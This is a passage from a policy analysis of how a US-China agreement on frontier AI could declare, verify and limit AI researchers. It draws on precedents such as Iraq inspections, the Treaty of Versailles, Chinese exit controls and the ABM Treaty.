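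Other governments have left research out of their declarations. In October 2003, before it began applying the protocol, Iran gave the IAEA what it called a full account of its nuclear activities. The account omitted work on a more advanced centrifuge, which inspectors learned about within months.

If a declaration seems incomplete or inconsistent, the IAEA can ask for an explanation and then for access to the site, usually with 24 hours' notice. It is not allowed to check every declaration systematically. Inspectors can look around, examine records and take surface samples, which can reveal traces of uranium or plutonium years later. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they may also interview the people who run the site. Research that never involved nuclear material leaves no such traces, and neither does a forbidden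 AI experiment once its owner has deleted the files. Inspectors of AI research would therefore depend more on records and on what people tell them.

### Names and private interviews in Iraq

UN Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, gave Iraq 30 days to fully declare its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, including any it said were civilian. Inspectors had the right to the names of everyone who worked or had ever worked on them. They could interview anyone they chose without an Iraqi official present, and could take people and their families abroad for interviews.

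Iraq's declaration ran to about 12,000 pages, but Iraq named few of the people who had worked on its weapons programmes. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the UN Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had named some 400 people in those fields and had since added about 80 more. Earlier inspectors had interviewed, or knew from documents, more than 3,500.

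The comparison suggests that inspectors could test any roster by collecting names independently, from papers, patents and interviews, and checking how many are on it. If they know of 200 people who should be listed and find 150 of them, the roster may be about three-quarters complete. This estimate will usually be too high, because the people a government most wants to hide are also the hardest for outsiders to identify.

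Private interviews were even harder to get than names. By late January, inspectors had asked 11 people to talk to them privately in Baghdad, and all had refused. By 7 March, they had asked 38, and ten had accepted, most of them in the previous week. Blix doubted that anyone could speak freely inside Iraq.

American and British forces invaded less than two weeks later and found no stockpiles of the banned weapons, most of which Iraq had apparently destroyed in 1991. Iraq's short list and its scientists' nervousness had looked like signs of a hidden arsenal, but poor records and fear of the government would have produced both. Inspectors could mistake an incomplete roster for proof of cheating, which should worry negotiators as much as the Soviet case does.

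Iraq accepted these terms only after losing one war and under the threat of another. Neither the United States nor China would accept them from the other. A realistic agreement would require something closer to the biological forms or the Additional Protocol.

### How long an AI roster would be

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes halting dangerous AI research. It estimates the size of several groups of people involved in this research to judge whether inspectors could keep track of them.

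| Group | Estimated size | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | Common belief in the field, and one laboratory head's estimate |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, with an allowance for other companies |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | None given |
| Employees of the main chip and hardware companies | About 1 million | Total staff of ten companies |
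| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of an online platform and students of a popular course |

A roster of 5,000 people would be manageable, since the Vienna negotiators were arguing over a discrepancy 30 times as large. But the figure of 5,000 is rough. The six contributor lists total 2,708 people, and Scher and colleagues nearly double this to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish comparable lists. The lists also follow different rules. Google credited 1,135 people for Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI credited 470 for GPT-5. The difference probably reflects how the companies assign credit more than the size of their teams. DeepSeek's list includes people in business and compliance.

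The choice of group would also affect which country appeared to be ahead. The three American lists contain 2,164 people, about four times the 544 on the three Chinese lists, but the two countries probably had similar numbers of NeurIPS authors by 2025.

The few researchers who can be trusted to develop a frontier model matter most and are the hardest to declare. David Luan, who ran Amazon's research on artificial general intelligence, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people whom he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop one. This was his judgement of ability and reliability, and another manager might list different people. A government could not produce such a list from tax records. It would have to ask the companies, which have good reason to keep the names from competitors.

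### Interviews as a check

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China interview people who used to work on the restricted subjects or now work on related ones. Each state would also monitor whether these people changed jobs, and place auditors in organisations where forbidden research would be hard to distinguish from permitted research. A parity agreement could use the same methods to check a declaration.

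Suppose a company declares that 40 people are working on speech recognition at one site. An inspector could interview several of them separately about what they did last month, whom they worked with and which machines they used, then compare their answers with each other and with the data centre's records. A false story is harder to keep consistent across 40 people than across two. But honest researchers would also refuse to discuss trade secrets, so inspectors could not treat a refusal to answer as evidence of cheating.

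The proposal allows a researcher's own government to oversee the interview and prevent misconduct. That protects the researcher from threats or offers by foreign officials, but it puts one of the government's own officials in the room, which Resolution 1441 was written to avoid. Two rivals would probably have to accept supervised interviews and give them less weight. Interviews in a third country would help only if the researcher's family could come too.

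Monitoring where researchers work and whether they still publish can reveal a hidden project even if nobody talks about it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. If 30 well-known AI researchers left their companies in the same month and nobody could say where they had gone, a rival would have reason to ask whether they had joined a secret project. But AI companies already publish less than they did, so a researcher who stops publishing is weaker evidence of secret work now than in 1942.

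### Whistleblowers

Scher and colleagues would let whistleblowers report treaty violations anonymously, to their own government or to an international body. Confidentiality agreements would not bind them, and retaliating against them would also violate the treaty. Other states would offer them and their families asylum and safe passage.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rate whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, unlike most technical methods for monitoring chips. They say it is unclear how effective such programmes would be, because that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, however, says that whistleblowing and interviews are likely to be effective.

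The more people who could report a secret project, the more likely it is that at least one will. If each of n people independently has a probability p of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The probabilities below are only illustrative.

| People who know | Chance of a report if p is 1% | Chance of a report if p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
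| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

A project with hundreds of staff would be difficult to conceal for several years unless the staff were very loyal or very frightened. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how small the chance can be that any one employee speaks out. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Whistleblowing is likely to work better in the United States than in China, where the state has more power over people who speak out and over their relatives. An agreement that relied on whistleblowing would therefore expose American violations more readily than Chinese ones, and American negotiators might object to that.

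Reports also need to be followed up. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors could visit a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the agreement's executive council approved by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The other would still learn something from the refusal and could continue its own intelligence work.

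### A list for recruiters and attackers

A rival could also use a full roster for recruitment. Companies already pay very large sums to hire leading AI researchers, and a list that showed who did what would save a recruiter much of the work. The asylum clause adds to the problem, because a researcher who reports a violation and moves to the rival state also brings know-how. The home government may see little difference between a whistleblower and a recruit. Scher and colleagues cite as one precedent for asylum an American law of 1992 that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons and other advanced technology. The United States was acquiring scientists as well as protecting itself from the spread of weapons.

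A list can also endanger the people on it. In 2007 the Security Council sanctioned Iranians by name, including the nuclear scientists Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi. Attackers wounded Abbasi in 2010 and killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020, and Israel killed Abbasi in an air strike in June 2025. Iran has accused IAEA inspectors of passing on scientists' names. Israel surely had other ways to identify these men, so it does not follow that a list led to their deaths. But a government that remembers those deaths will hesitate to give a rival the names of its best researchers. China would be unlikely to declare the team building its EUV machine, whose members reportedly used false names at work.

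Researchers with ties to both countries would face a particular risk. Many top researchers at American institutions graduated from Chinese universities, and some still have family in China. Beijing would learn from an American roster which of them worked on frontier models.

Much of what a roster would declare is already public, as its defenders can point out. Researchers' names appear on DeepSeek's papers and OpenAI's model announcements, and professional profiles supply the rest for people who publish. A declaration would add the names of people on secret or military projects, the people a government most wants to protect and a rival most wants to know about.

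### Job titles and skill

A company could shorten its list of declared researchers by changing job titles. Many employees at American AI companies have the title "member of technical staff", which covers both someone who manages training runs and someone who maintains the billing system. A rule based on titles would be like the Western rule in Vienna, which counted uniforms, and a rule based on what people do would be like the Eastern one. The two rules would produce different totals and different disputes.

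A rule tied to hardware would be harder to evade. The parties could count everyone whose account allows them to start a training run above a certain size on a declared cluster. Inspectors could check this in the cluster's records, and changing someone's job title would not remove them from the count. A company could still have one person submit jobs for 20 others, but this would slow its work and look odd in the records. The rule would leave out people who contribute only ideas, and the parties would have to decide whether an AI agent with its own account counts as a researcher. They could also borrow the waiting period from the 1992 accord, so that a researcher who moved to a military laboratory or an undeclared company would still be counted for a year.

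Even accurate rosters of equal length would not establish parity, because headcount does not measure skill. But they would let a rival see whether a laboratory had doubled in size since last year or a whole team had disappeared from the declaration, and ask why.

### Declaring projects in place of names

Many of these objections are to naming individuals, and a declaration could leave names out. Governments could report organisations, sites and projects, as they do under the Additional Protocol, and give staff numbers and disciplines, as they do on the biological forms. In a typical entry, a government might report that a company in Hangzhou or San Francisco has between 200 and 300 technical staff at a site, that about a third of its computing power goes to research, and that its main projects concern reasoning, robotics and more efficient training. The government could also describe the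 company's training data in general terms.

The home government would keep the list of names. When inspectors had a question about a project, they could ask to meet a few of its staff, chosen at random by number, and learn only those people's identities. To prove that it had not altered the list since declaring it, the government could give its rival a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry, a code that reveals nothing about the entry but would no longer match if anyone changed it. Arms-control researchers have proposed a similar method for lists of nuclear warheads. Fingerprints cannot show that the original list was complete, so inspectors would still need whistleblowers and their own intelligence to find anyone left out.

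A rival could best check such a declaration when projects are large. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice an effort that involves many researchers and chips, but concede that it might miss a few people working on an unconventional approach with ordinary computers. Missing such a group matters less for parity than for a ban, unless the group finds a method that makes every chip much more productive.

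Project descriptions would also reveal some research plans, so companies would keep them vague. "More efficient training" could mean a routine improvement or the successor to the Transformer. The Additional Protocol limits the problem by exempting theoretical and basic scientific research. That exemption is tolerable in nuclear technology because a state with a new theory of enrichment still needs years to build a plant. An AI developer might use a new theory within weeks on chips it already has, so the same exemption in an AI agreement would leave out some of the research that a rival most needs to know about.

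## Limits on the number and movement of researchers

Two rivals that wanted parity in talent might agree to declare their researchers and also to cap how many people work in a field, restrict whom they may work for, or stop them from leaving the country. Governments have imposed all of these limits before, but mostly on their own citizens or on a country they had defeated, so there is little precedent for equals agreeing to them.

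### A cap on the number of trained people

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers. If Scher and colleagues are right that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a cap on frontier AI staff would cover roughly as many people as the treaty's limit on officers.

A country can train many more soldiers than a cap on its army allows to serve at once. After Napoleon limited the Prussian army to 42,000 men in 1808, Prussia gave recruits brief training and sent them home as a reserve, though it trained fewer than legend later claimed. The Treaty of Versailles tried to stop Germany from doing the same by requiring soldiers to enlist for 12 years and new officers to serve for 25. No more than 5% could leave early in any year. If every soldier served his full term, about 8,000 of the 96,000 men below officer rank would return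 to civilian life each year, compared with all 96,000 under one-year service.

The treaty also had to restrict education. It tied the number of students at military schools to the number of vacancies for officers, and barred universities and shooting clubs from involvement in military matters. An equivalent rule for AI would limit places on computer-science courses, which also train people for thousands of harmless jobs. Neither government could easily hold an engineer to one laboratory for 12 years. Without such a rule, a company could train people on short contracts and rehire them if the agreement collapsed.

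Germany preserved its military skills despite the Treaty of Versailles. It had to dissolve its General Staff, but gave much of the same work to an office with a different name. Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army in the early 1920s, trained soldiers to do the job of the rank above, so that a small army could become the core of a large one. A front company in the Netherlands kept German submarine designers in work by selling designs to foreign navies. From the mid-1920s until 1933, the Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty, hosted secret German schools for pilots and tank crews.

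The treaty's limits still delayed German rearmament, because Germany had to train a generation of men later than it otherwise would have. When Hitler announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions in 1935, most German men born between 1901 and 1913 had received no military training, and the army was short of experienced officers.

A cap on AI researchers would probably delay a state for less time than a cap on soldiers, because an engineer can practise on rented chips or in a permitted job, whereas a civilian cannot practise commanding a division. A company that had to cut its staff would also keep its best people and give more of the remaining work to AI agents. A cap on researchers would therefore limit research labour only if the agreement also limited chips. Finally, Germany accepted its troop cap because it had lost a war, whereas European countries chose their own generous troop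 ceilings in 1992.

### Restrictions on whom people may work for

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted what *US persons* may do for advanced chip factories in China. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and anyone inside the United States. These people need a licence to help a Chinese factory make logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, or certain advanced memory chips, even if no American product is involved. Shipping or servicing the factory's equipment counts as help. The rule does not apply to work on AI models.

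Within days of the rule's announcement, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American equipment makers withdrew staff from YMTC, a Chinese memory chip maker. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. In 2023, the Commerce Department exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, so the rule then applied mainly to people employed by Chinese firms.

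A rule based on nationality lets people choose whether to give up their citizenship or their job. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese chip equipment maker AMEC, was once an American citizen, but the company's annual report published in 2025 listed him as Chinese. The United States would have lost any further control over his work, while China kept his experience.

It is hard to tell how much the rule slowed Chinese chipmaking, because the United States restricted equipment exports on the same day. The two measures together did not stop China's SMIC, which was making seven-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones within a year. Unlike a travel ban, the rule lets Americans live in Shanghai and take jobs there that it does not cover.

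American export controls also apply inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a *deemed export*. The company may therefore need a licence before it can put a Chinese engineer on a project. The rule exempts permanent residents and refugees, published information, and basic research that scientists intend to publish.

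The deemed-export rule could matter for AI because so many researchers at American institutions come from China. But it covers only technologies on a control list, and most AI methods are not on it. A January 2025 regulation would have added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the list, but the government rescinded it that May. The October 2022 chip controls exempted deemed exports from their new licence requirements, presumably because American chip companies depend on foreign engineers. A stricter rule would keep some secrets from Chinese nationals, but it would also give many of them a reason to return to China.

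### China's lists of people who need approval to travel

China has begun to treat leading AI researchers at private companies much as it treats nuclear scientists. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported in *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, carried by The Straits Times, that some founders, researchers and executives at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. Officials reportedly choose people for their importance to the country, not just for their seniority or employer. Previously, some AI engineers at private firms had to report their travel plans but did not always need permission.

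In September, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also need approval, even for short trips. Officials had notified several people and planned to add others over time. It was unclear whether the requirement applied to the families of everyone on the list.

Both reports rely on unnamed people familiar with the matter. China's industry ministry did not respond to a request for comment on either, and the government has not published a list or a rule for compiling one, so the number of people affected is unknown. Later reporting adds only a little support. In Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, several Chinese founders who had recently arrived in Singapore mention the restrictions on families as a reason not to return, but they cite press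 reports rather than notices they had received.

### The exit regulation of September 2026

A separate, public regulation took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4 lets the Commerce Ministry and other central departments stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Bans for the article's other offences last between six months and three years, but a ban under the technology clause has no fixed term. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) gives the regulation's aims as standardising border controls, protecting travellers' rights and safeguarding national security. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the full wording.

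Commentators disagree about how much the regulation changes. Song and Guan, of the law firm Han Kun, argue that it creates no general system of exit approval, and that officials cannot use it to stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. They read the technology clause as requiring an actual violation. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note from a Japanese trade-security body, describes the clause as a clear legal basis for an exit ban whenever someone might threaten national security. The wording supports Song and Guan's reading, but the difference may matter little in practice, because China's existing exit law already allows exit bans on national-security grounds.

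If Song and Guan are right, Beijing would need a legal basis other than the regulation for the approval lists, which reportedly include people because of their importance rather than anything they have done.

The regulation requires officials to tell people in writing why they cannot leave and how to appeal, but lets them withhold this notice where it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. A researcher could therefore first learn of a ban at the airport. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) quotes a Taiwanese official, Shen Yu-chung, who said that the rules "legalize" border practices that previously had no legal foundation and give enforcement agencies more discretion. As a Taiwanese official, Shen is not a neutral source on China, but the provision on withholding notice supports his claim about discretion.

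### Manus

The Manus case shows how a government can use control over people to recover a company that has moved abroad. Manus, a start-up from Wuhan that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025 and cut most of its staff in China. On 29 December that year, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion.

China then investigated the sale. CISTEC cites press reports that in March 2026 the authorities barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China, and a Financial Times report said the ban covered two co-founders. The Hindustan Times article describes the exit bans as temporary. China ordered the sale undone on 27 April, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. Manus resumed independent operations under its original founders on 1 September and began hiring people to develop products for the Chinese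 market. It then raised over $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped*.

Moving Manus's registration to Singapore did not protect its sale to Meta while its founders were in China. From Beijing's point of view, the controls worked, because the founding team is independent of Meta and is working for Chinese customers again. But the controls may not have kept all of the know-how from Meta, which had already begun to integrate Manus's staff and technology. 黃 (2026) cautions in *怕都跑去美國？* that there is no evidence that the case directly caused the travel restrictions on AI staff and their families.

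Beijing has since turned to export controls to block such sales. On 16 October 2026, it proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited or restricted exports. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) explains that comments on the draft were due by 15 November, but companies had to register any export of these technologies from the day of the announcement. A change of control from a Chinese to a foreign owner triggers registration. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that this "effectively codifies the Manus case", because a company could no longer escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving its headquarters.

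The longer list also widens the exit regulation. A researcher who takes a listed technology abroad without permission would break technology export rules, and the Commerce Ministry could then stop that person from travelling again. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether cloud storage, remote access or even a conversation might count as a transfer. China may therefore be moving towards something like the American idea of a deemed export, which treats a person's knowledge as the export.

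### American visa policy

While China restricts departures, the United States mostly restricts arrivals. American companies hire many foreign engineers on the H-1B visa. The government caps new H-1B visas at 85,000 a year, but universities and non-profit research centres are exempt. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee for many applicants from abroad. Employers paid it for only 85 people in the first five months, according to *Proposed visa fees could top $200K*, and the number of such applicants fell by 87%. BioSpace's *As H-1B visa changes keep coming, biopharmas adjust hiring approach* reports that entries for the annual visa lottery fell from 343,981 to 211,600.

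Two federal judges have blocked the fee, and the government has appealed against the first ruling. In August 2026, it proposed a different fee of $103,265 for every visa under the cap. Xinhua's *U.S. Homeland Security proposes H-1B fee exceeding 100,000 USD on new grounds* (2026) cites a warning that this would significantly burden technology companies that hire foreign graduates of American universities. These graduates make up much of the American AI talent pool. Quaggin's *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* (2026) reports on separate plans that would affect people earlier, when they come to study.

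None of these figures is specific to AI researchers, and the effect on the best researchers may be small. A laboratory that pays someone a million dollars a year can afford the fee, though a start-up might not be able to. Financial Express' *Vance says H-1B should bring ‘actual geniuses’, not ‘lower-wage’ replacements* reports that the lottery has favoured higher-paid workers since February 2026, which should improve a leading researcher's chances. *Closing America’s Front Door* (O'Brien, 2026) still calls the United States the premier destination for top scientists.

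American visa restrictions and Chinese exit controls both shift the balance of talent toward China, because a Chinese graduate may end up in a Chinese laboratory whether the United States refuses entry or China refuses permission to leave. If the United States wanted parity in talent, or a lead, it would gain more by reversing its own policy than by asking China to change.

### Paying scientists to stay

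Governments can also give researchers a reason not to leave. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists had tiny salaries or none, and Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994. Former weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, and the Center paid them directly for their work on the projects it selected. Over the next two decades it supported tens of thousands of people.

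Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists to see whether Western aid made them less willing to work in rogue states. About 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so.

The survey is encouraging evidence but not proof, because the scientists who won grants may have had better prospects at home or liked the West more to begin with, and those who said they would consider a job might not have taken it. The programmes could also fund the wrong people. American auditors reported in 2007 that, in the projects they reviewed, more than half the scientists paid by a related US Energy Department programme had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction.

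Russia accepted foreign money while it was poor. It announced its withdrawal from the Center in 2010 and left in 2015, and the Center moved to Kazakhstan. Rivals can therefore cooperate to keep scientists in one of their countries, but this arrangement depended on one rival being unable to pay its own scientists and on both fearing the same third countries.

The same approach would cost far more in AI. Paying 5,000 researchers a million dollars each would take $5 billion a year, and the best of them can earn much more. Two large governments could afford that, but it would help only if the researchers had no permitted work they would rather do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which drafted a proposal to halt the development of superintelligence, suggests paying former AI developers to do safer research. It notes that this would also force countries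 outside the agreement to offer more to hire them. Under a parity agreement most researchers would keep their jobs, so payments would matter mainly for people whose projects the agreement had ended.

### The right to leave

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) recognises everyone's right to leave any country, including their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes this right binding on states that ratify it. The United States has ratified it, but China has only signed it. The covenant allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary to protect interests such as national security. In 1999, the UN committee that interprets the covenant said that restrictions must be proportionate, and that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets.

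A temporary travel ban on someone who has broken an export law, with written reasons and a chance to appeal, might pass this test. A standing requirement that valuable researchers get approval to travel probably would not, especially without a published rule. The reported restriction on families is harder to defend, because a researcher's child usually knows no secrets and the restriction presumably serves mainly to make sure the researcher comes back.

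The committee's view of state secrets makes it hard to defend the controls by arguing that AI is now as sensitive as nuclear weapons and that a state may protect itself before the damage is done. A company's training methods are at most comparable to state secrets, and governments can protect them by restricting what researchers disclose or whom they work for. The American rule on chip factories is less intrusive in this respect than an exit ban, although it too can end people's careers.

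The United States would also find it awkward to sign an agreement that relied on exit bans. The Soviet Union refused to let many Jewish citizens emigrate because they had once had access to secret work, and in 1974 Congress responded by tying trade with communist countries to the freedom to emigrate. If Washington accepted a promise by Beijing to keep its AI researchers at home, it would be endorsing a practice it spent years opposing. American visa restrictions do not raise the same legal problem, since nobody has a general right to enter another country, but a person whom no other country will admit can make little use of the right to leave.

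### Leaving before the controls apply

Exit controls can also encourage the departures they are meant to prevent. The approval lists reportedly cover people who are already important, so a young engineer who hopes to work abroad has a reason to leave before being listed. Bloomberg mentions this risk in both of its reports.

Controls on researchers' travel could leave China with fewer researchers if they prompt more graduates to go abroad immediately. As a rough illustration, suppose that China produces 1,000 promising AI graduates in a year and 30% go abroad immediately, about the share of Chinese-trained authors at NeurIPS 2025 who no longer worked in China. If a tenth of the rest leave later in their careers, 630 remain. Controls that prevent every later departure but raise the share who leave immediately to 37% would also keep 630. Above 37%, China would have fewer researchers than it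 would without controls. The controls could also deter researchers already abroad from coming home. Yang Zhilin might have hesitated to return and found Moonshot if he had expected to need permission for every trip.

East Germany is an extreme example of exit controls. About 30,000 people left in July 1961, partly because they feared that the border would soon close, and the government began building the Berlin Wall the next month. The Wall stopped most emigration, so exit controls can keep people in if a government is willing to make them nearly total.

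Evidence from Chinese AI is so far only anecdotal. According to the Hindustan Times article, some entrepreneurs now go to Singapore with little more than an idea and build their companies there, giving up Chinese grants and subsidies. Money is also much of the reason they leave. The managers of one Singapore-registered company, whose engineers mostly work in Chengdu, think it would be worth 10 to 15 times as much in America as in China. Many founders would presumably leave for a higher valuation even if they could travel freely.

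Controls may still make sense to Beijing if a few senior people matter more than many junior ones. A government that loses 50 graduates but keeps the person who knows how to run its best laboratory may be better off, at least for some years.

### Agreeing not to recruit

The United States and China have imposed these controls separately. When Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026, they still disagreed over AI chips and export controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists agreements on trade, investment and communication about AI risks from their earlier meetings, but none on researchers.

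Rival states could start by promising not to recruit each other's researchers. The Treaty of Versailles included a similar promise. Germany had to prevent its citizens from leaving to train foreign forces, and the Allies promised in return not to employ Germans as military instructors. The promise did not bind countries outside the treaty, and from the late 1920s German officers advised Chiang Kai-shek's army in China.

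A modern pledge could apply only to governments. China would no longer pay scientists in the United States to move, as it has through its Thousand Talents programme, and American agencies would not single out Chinese researchers for offers of visas or money. Anyone could still apply for a job abroad, which would respect the right to leave. Each side could look for violations by asking its own researchers what offers they had received.

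A pledge between governments not to recruit each other's researchers would do little for parity, because companies do most of the recruiting. Extending the pledge to companies would need new American legislation. In 2010, the US Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other technology companies stop promising not to approach one another's staff, and some of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees. A broad pledge would also hurt the United States more than China, because it relies far more on foreign researchers, so Washington would want something in return.

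Another possibility is to adjust the count without restricting movement. With a waiting period like the one in the 1992 troop accord, a researcher who changed countries would still count towards the former country for a year or two. Neither side could then immediately improve its declared figures by hiring a rival's team, although the new employer would still benefit from the researchers' work right away.

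### Researchers who go to third countries

Rivals have more reason to cooperate when both would lose from a researcher's departure. In 2006, the United States and China both voted for a UN Security Council resolution that called on states not to give Iranians specialised teaching that could help Iran's sensitive nuclear work. Although the two were rivals, neither wanted Iran to acquire a bomb.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team applies this reasoning to AI, warning that few people can advance frontier AI, so a country outside an agreement could gain a great deal by hiring even a few of them. Under its proposal, citizens of member countries could not fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere, and would risk arrest if they moved abroad to do it. Governments would also discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states, as the United States already does for staff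 at some research offices. These rules restrict what people do after they leave more than whether they may leave, so they are easier to reconcile with the right to leave a country.

Limits on the number and movement of researchers suit a ban on research better than an agreement on parity. Under a ban, a researcher who flees to continue forbidden work is a danger to every member. Under a parity agreement the work is legal, and the two sides would have to decide how a move to a third country affects the balance. If only the United States and China signed the treaty, Britain, Canada and Singapore would all be third countries. An American who moved from San Francisco to London might still help the United States, since Britain is an ally and the new employer could be American. A Chinese founder who moved to Singapore might end up working for either side, as Manus did within a year.

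## Limits on research itself

Two governments cannot cap what their engineers know, but they can sometimes restrict the work through which engineers learn more. Just as a ban on nuclear tests deprives weapons designers of practice, a limit on large training runs would keep AI researchers from finding out which methods work at scale. Arms-control negotiators have restricted such work on missile defences, nuclear explosions and Iran's centrifuges. They mostly set the limit at the stage of research where a rival could see the work.

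### Missile defence and the free laboratory

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to build nationwide defences against ballistic missiles. National Academies Press' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* explains that, after a 1974 amendment, each side could keep one defended site with up to 100 interceptors. The treaty therefore set parity in deployed weapons, but for some technologies it also restricted work before deployment. Article V, which The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* reprints, obliged each side "not to develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

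The treaty did not say where research ended and development began. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in 1972 that the ban started when a prototype left the laboratory for field testing. One reason he gave was that earlier work would be hard to verify with the satellites and other remote sensors the two sides relied on. A CIA article on Soviet weapons research similarly describes how a rival can hide a new weapon's design, laboratory tests and prototype until the first flight test.

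Both sides continued their research throughout the 1970s. In 1983, President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop a missile shield, and his administration argued that it could continue for several years as research without breaking the treaty. The programme was expected to cost about $24 billion between 1985 and 1989. The Soviet Union responded in 1985 by seeking a ban that would include research on "space-strike arms", according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev demanded that the work stay in the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

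American planners also designed one space laser experiment to fire at spacecraft instead of missiles, so that they could argue it was not a test of missile defence. A limit that starts at field testing gives engineers a reason to describe field tests as something else.

Even so, neither side built a nationwide defence before the United States left the treaty in June 2002 (date from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, NTI). Both sides could tolerate unrestricted research because a missile defence needs large radars that take years to build in plain view, so each would have had plenty of warning before the other could put a laboratory discovery to use. A new way to train AI models gives much less warning, because a developer with enough chips can use it in its next training run.

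### Nuclear tests as a forbidden experiment

The nuclear test bans prohibit one kind of experiment and allow most other weapons research. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground, where they were hard to detect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but allows computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. India objected during the negotiations that the established nuclear powers could keep improving their weapons this way, and refused to sign.

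Nuclear test explosions are suited to a ban because other states can detect the shaking of the ground and any radioactive gas released. A worldwide network of monitoring stations detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although it was equivalent to less than a thousand tons of TNT. Very small explosions are harder to rule out. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing the ban in full, which Russia denied. The test ban treaty has never entered into force because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it, but most nuclear powers stopped testing in the 1990s.

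A ban on experiments that applies equally to both sides still leaves an advantage to the side that has already run more of them. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests when it stopped, and China about 45. American designers therefore had far more data for checking their simulations, and the ban made it harder for China to catch up. If the two countries stopped large AI experiments, the side with more records of past experiments would have a similar advantage.

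### Iran's centrifuge timetable

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a timetable for research on centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Iran wanted to replace its old model, the IR-1, with faster ones. For ten years, it could use uranium in research on only four advanced models, and it could not accumulate the enriched product. It could test the IR-4 in a chain of no more than ten machines. After eight and a half years, it could begin testing up to 30 each of two newer models, the IR-6 and IR-8. Because inspectors could count the machines, negotiators could slow engineers' learning by limiting the equipment available for research.

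The deal also banned several activities useful for designing a bomb, including computer simulations of nuclear explosive devices, and set no end date for the ban. Simulation is the closest of these precedents to AI research, because people can do it in an ordinary office. It was also among the hardest to check. In 2017 the head of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, said his inspectors had limited means of verifying this part of the deal, and Russia argued that they had no mandate to do so.

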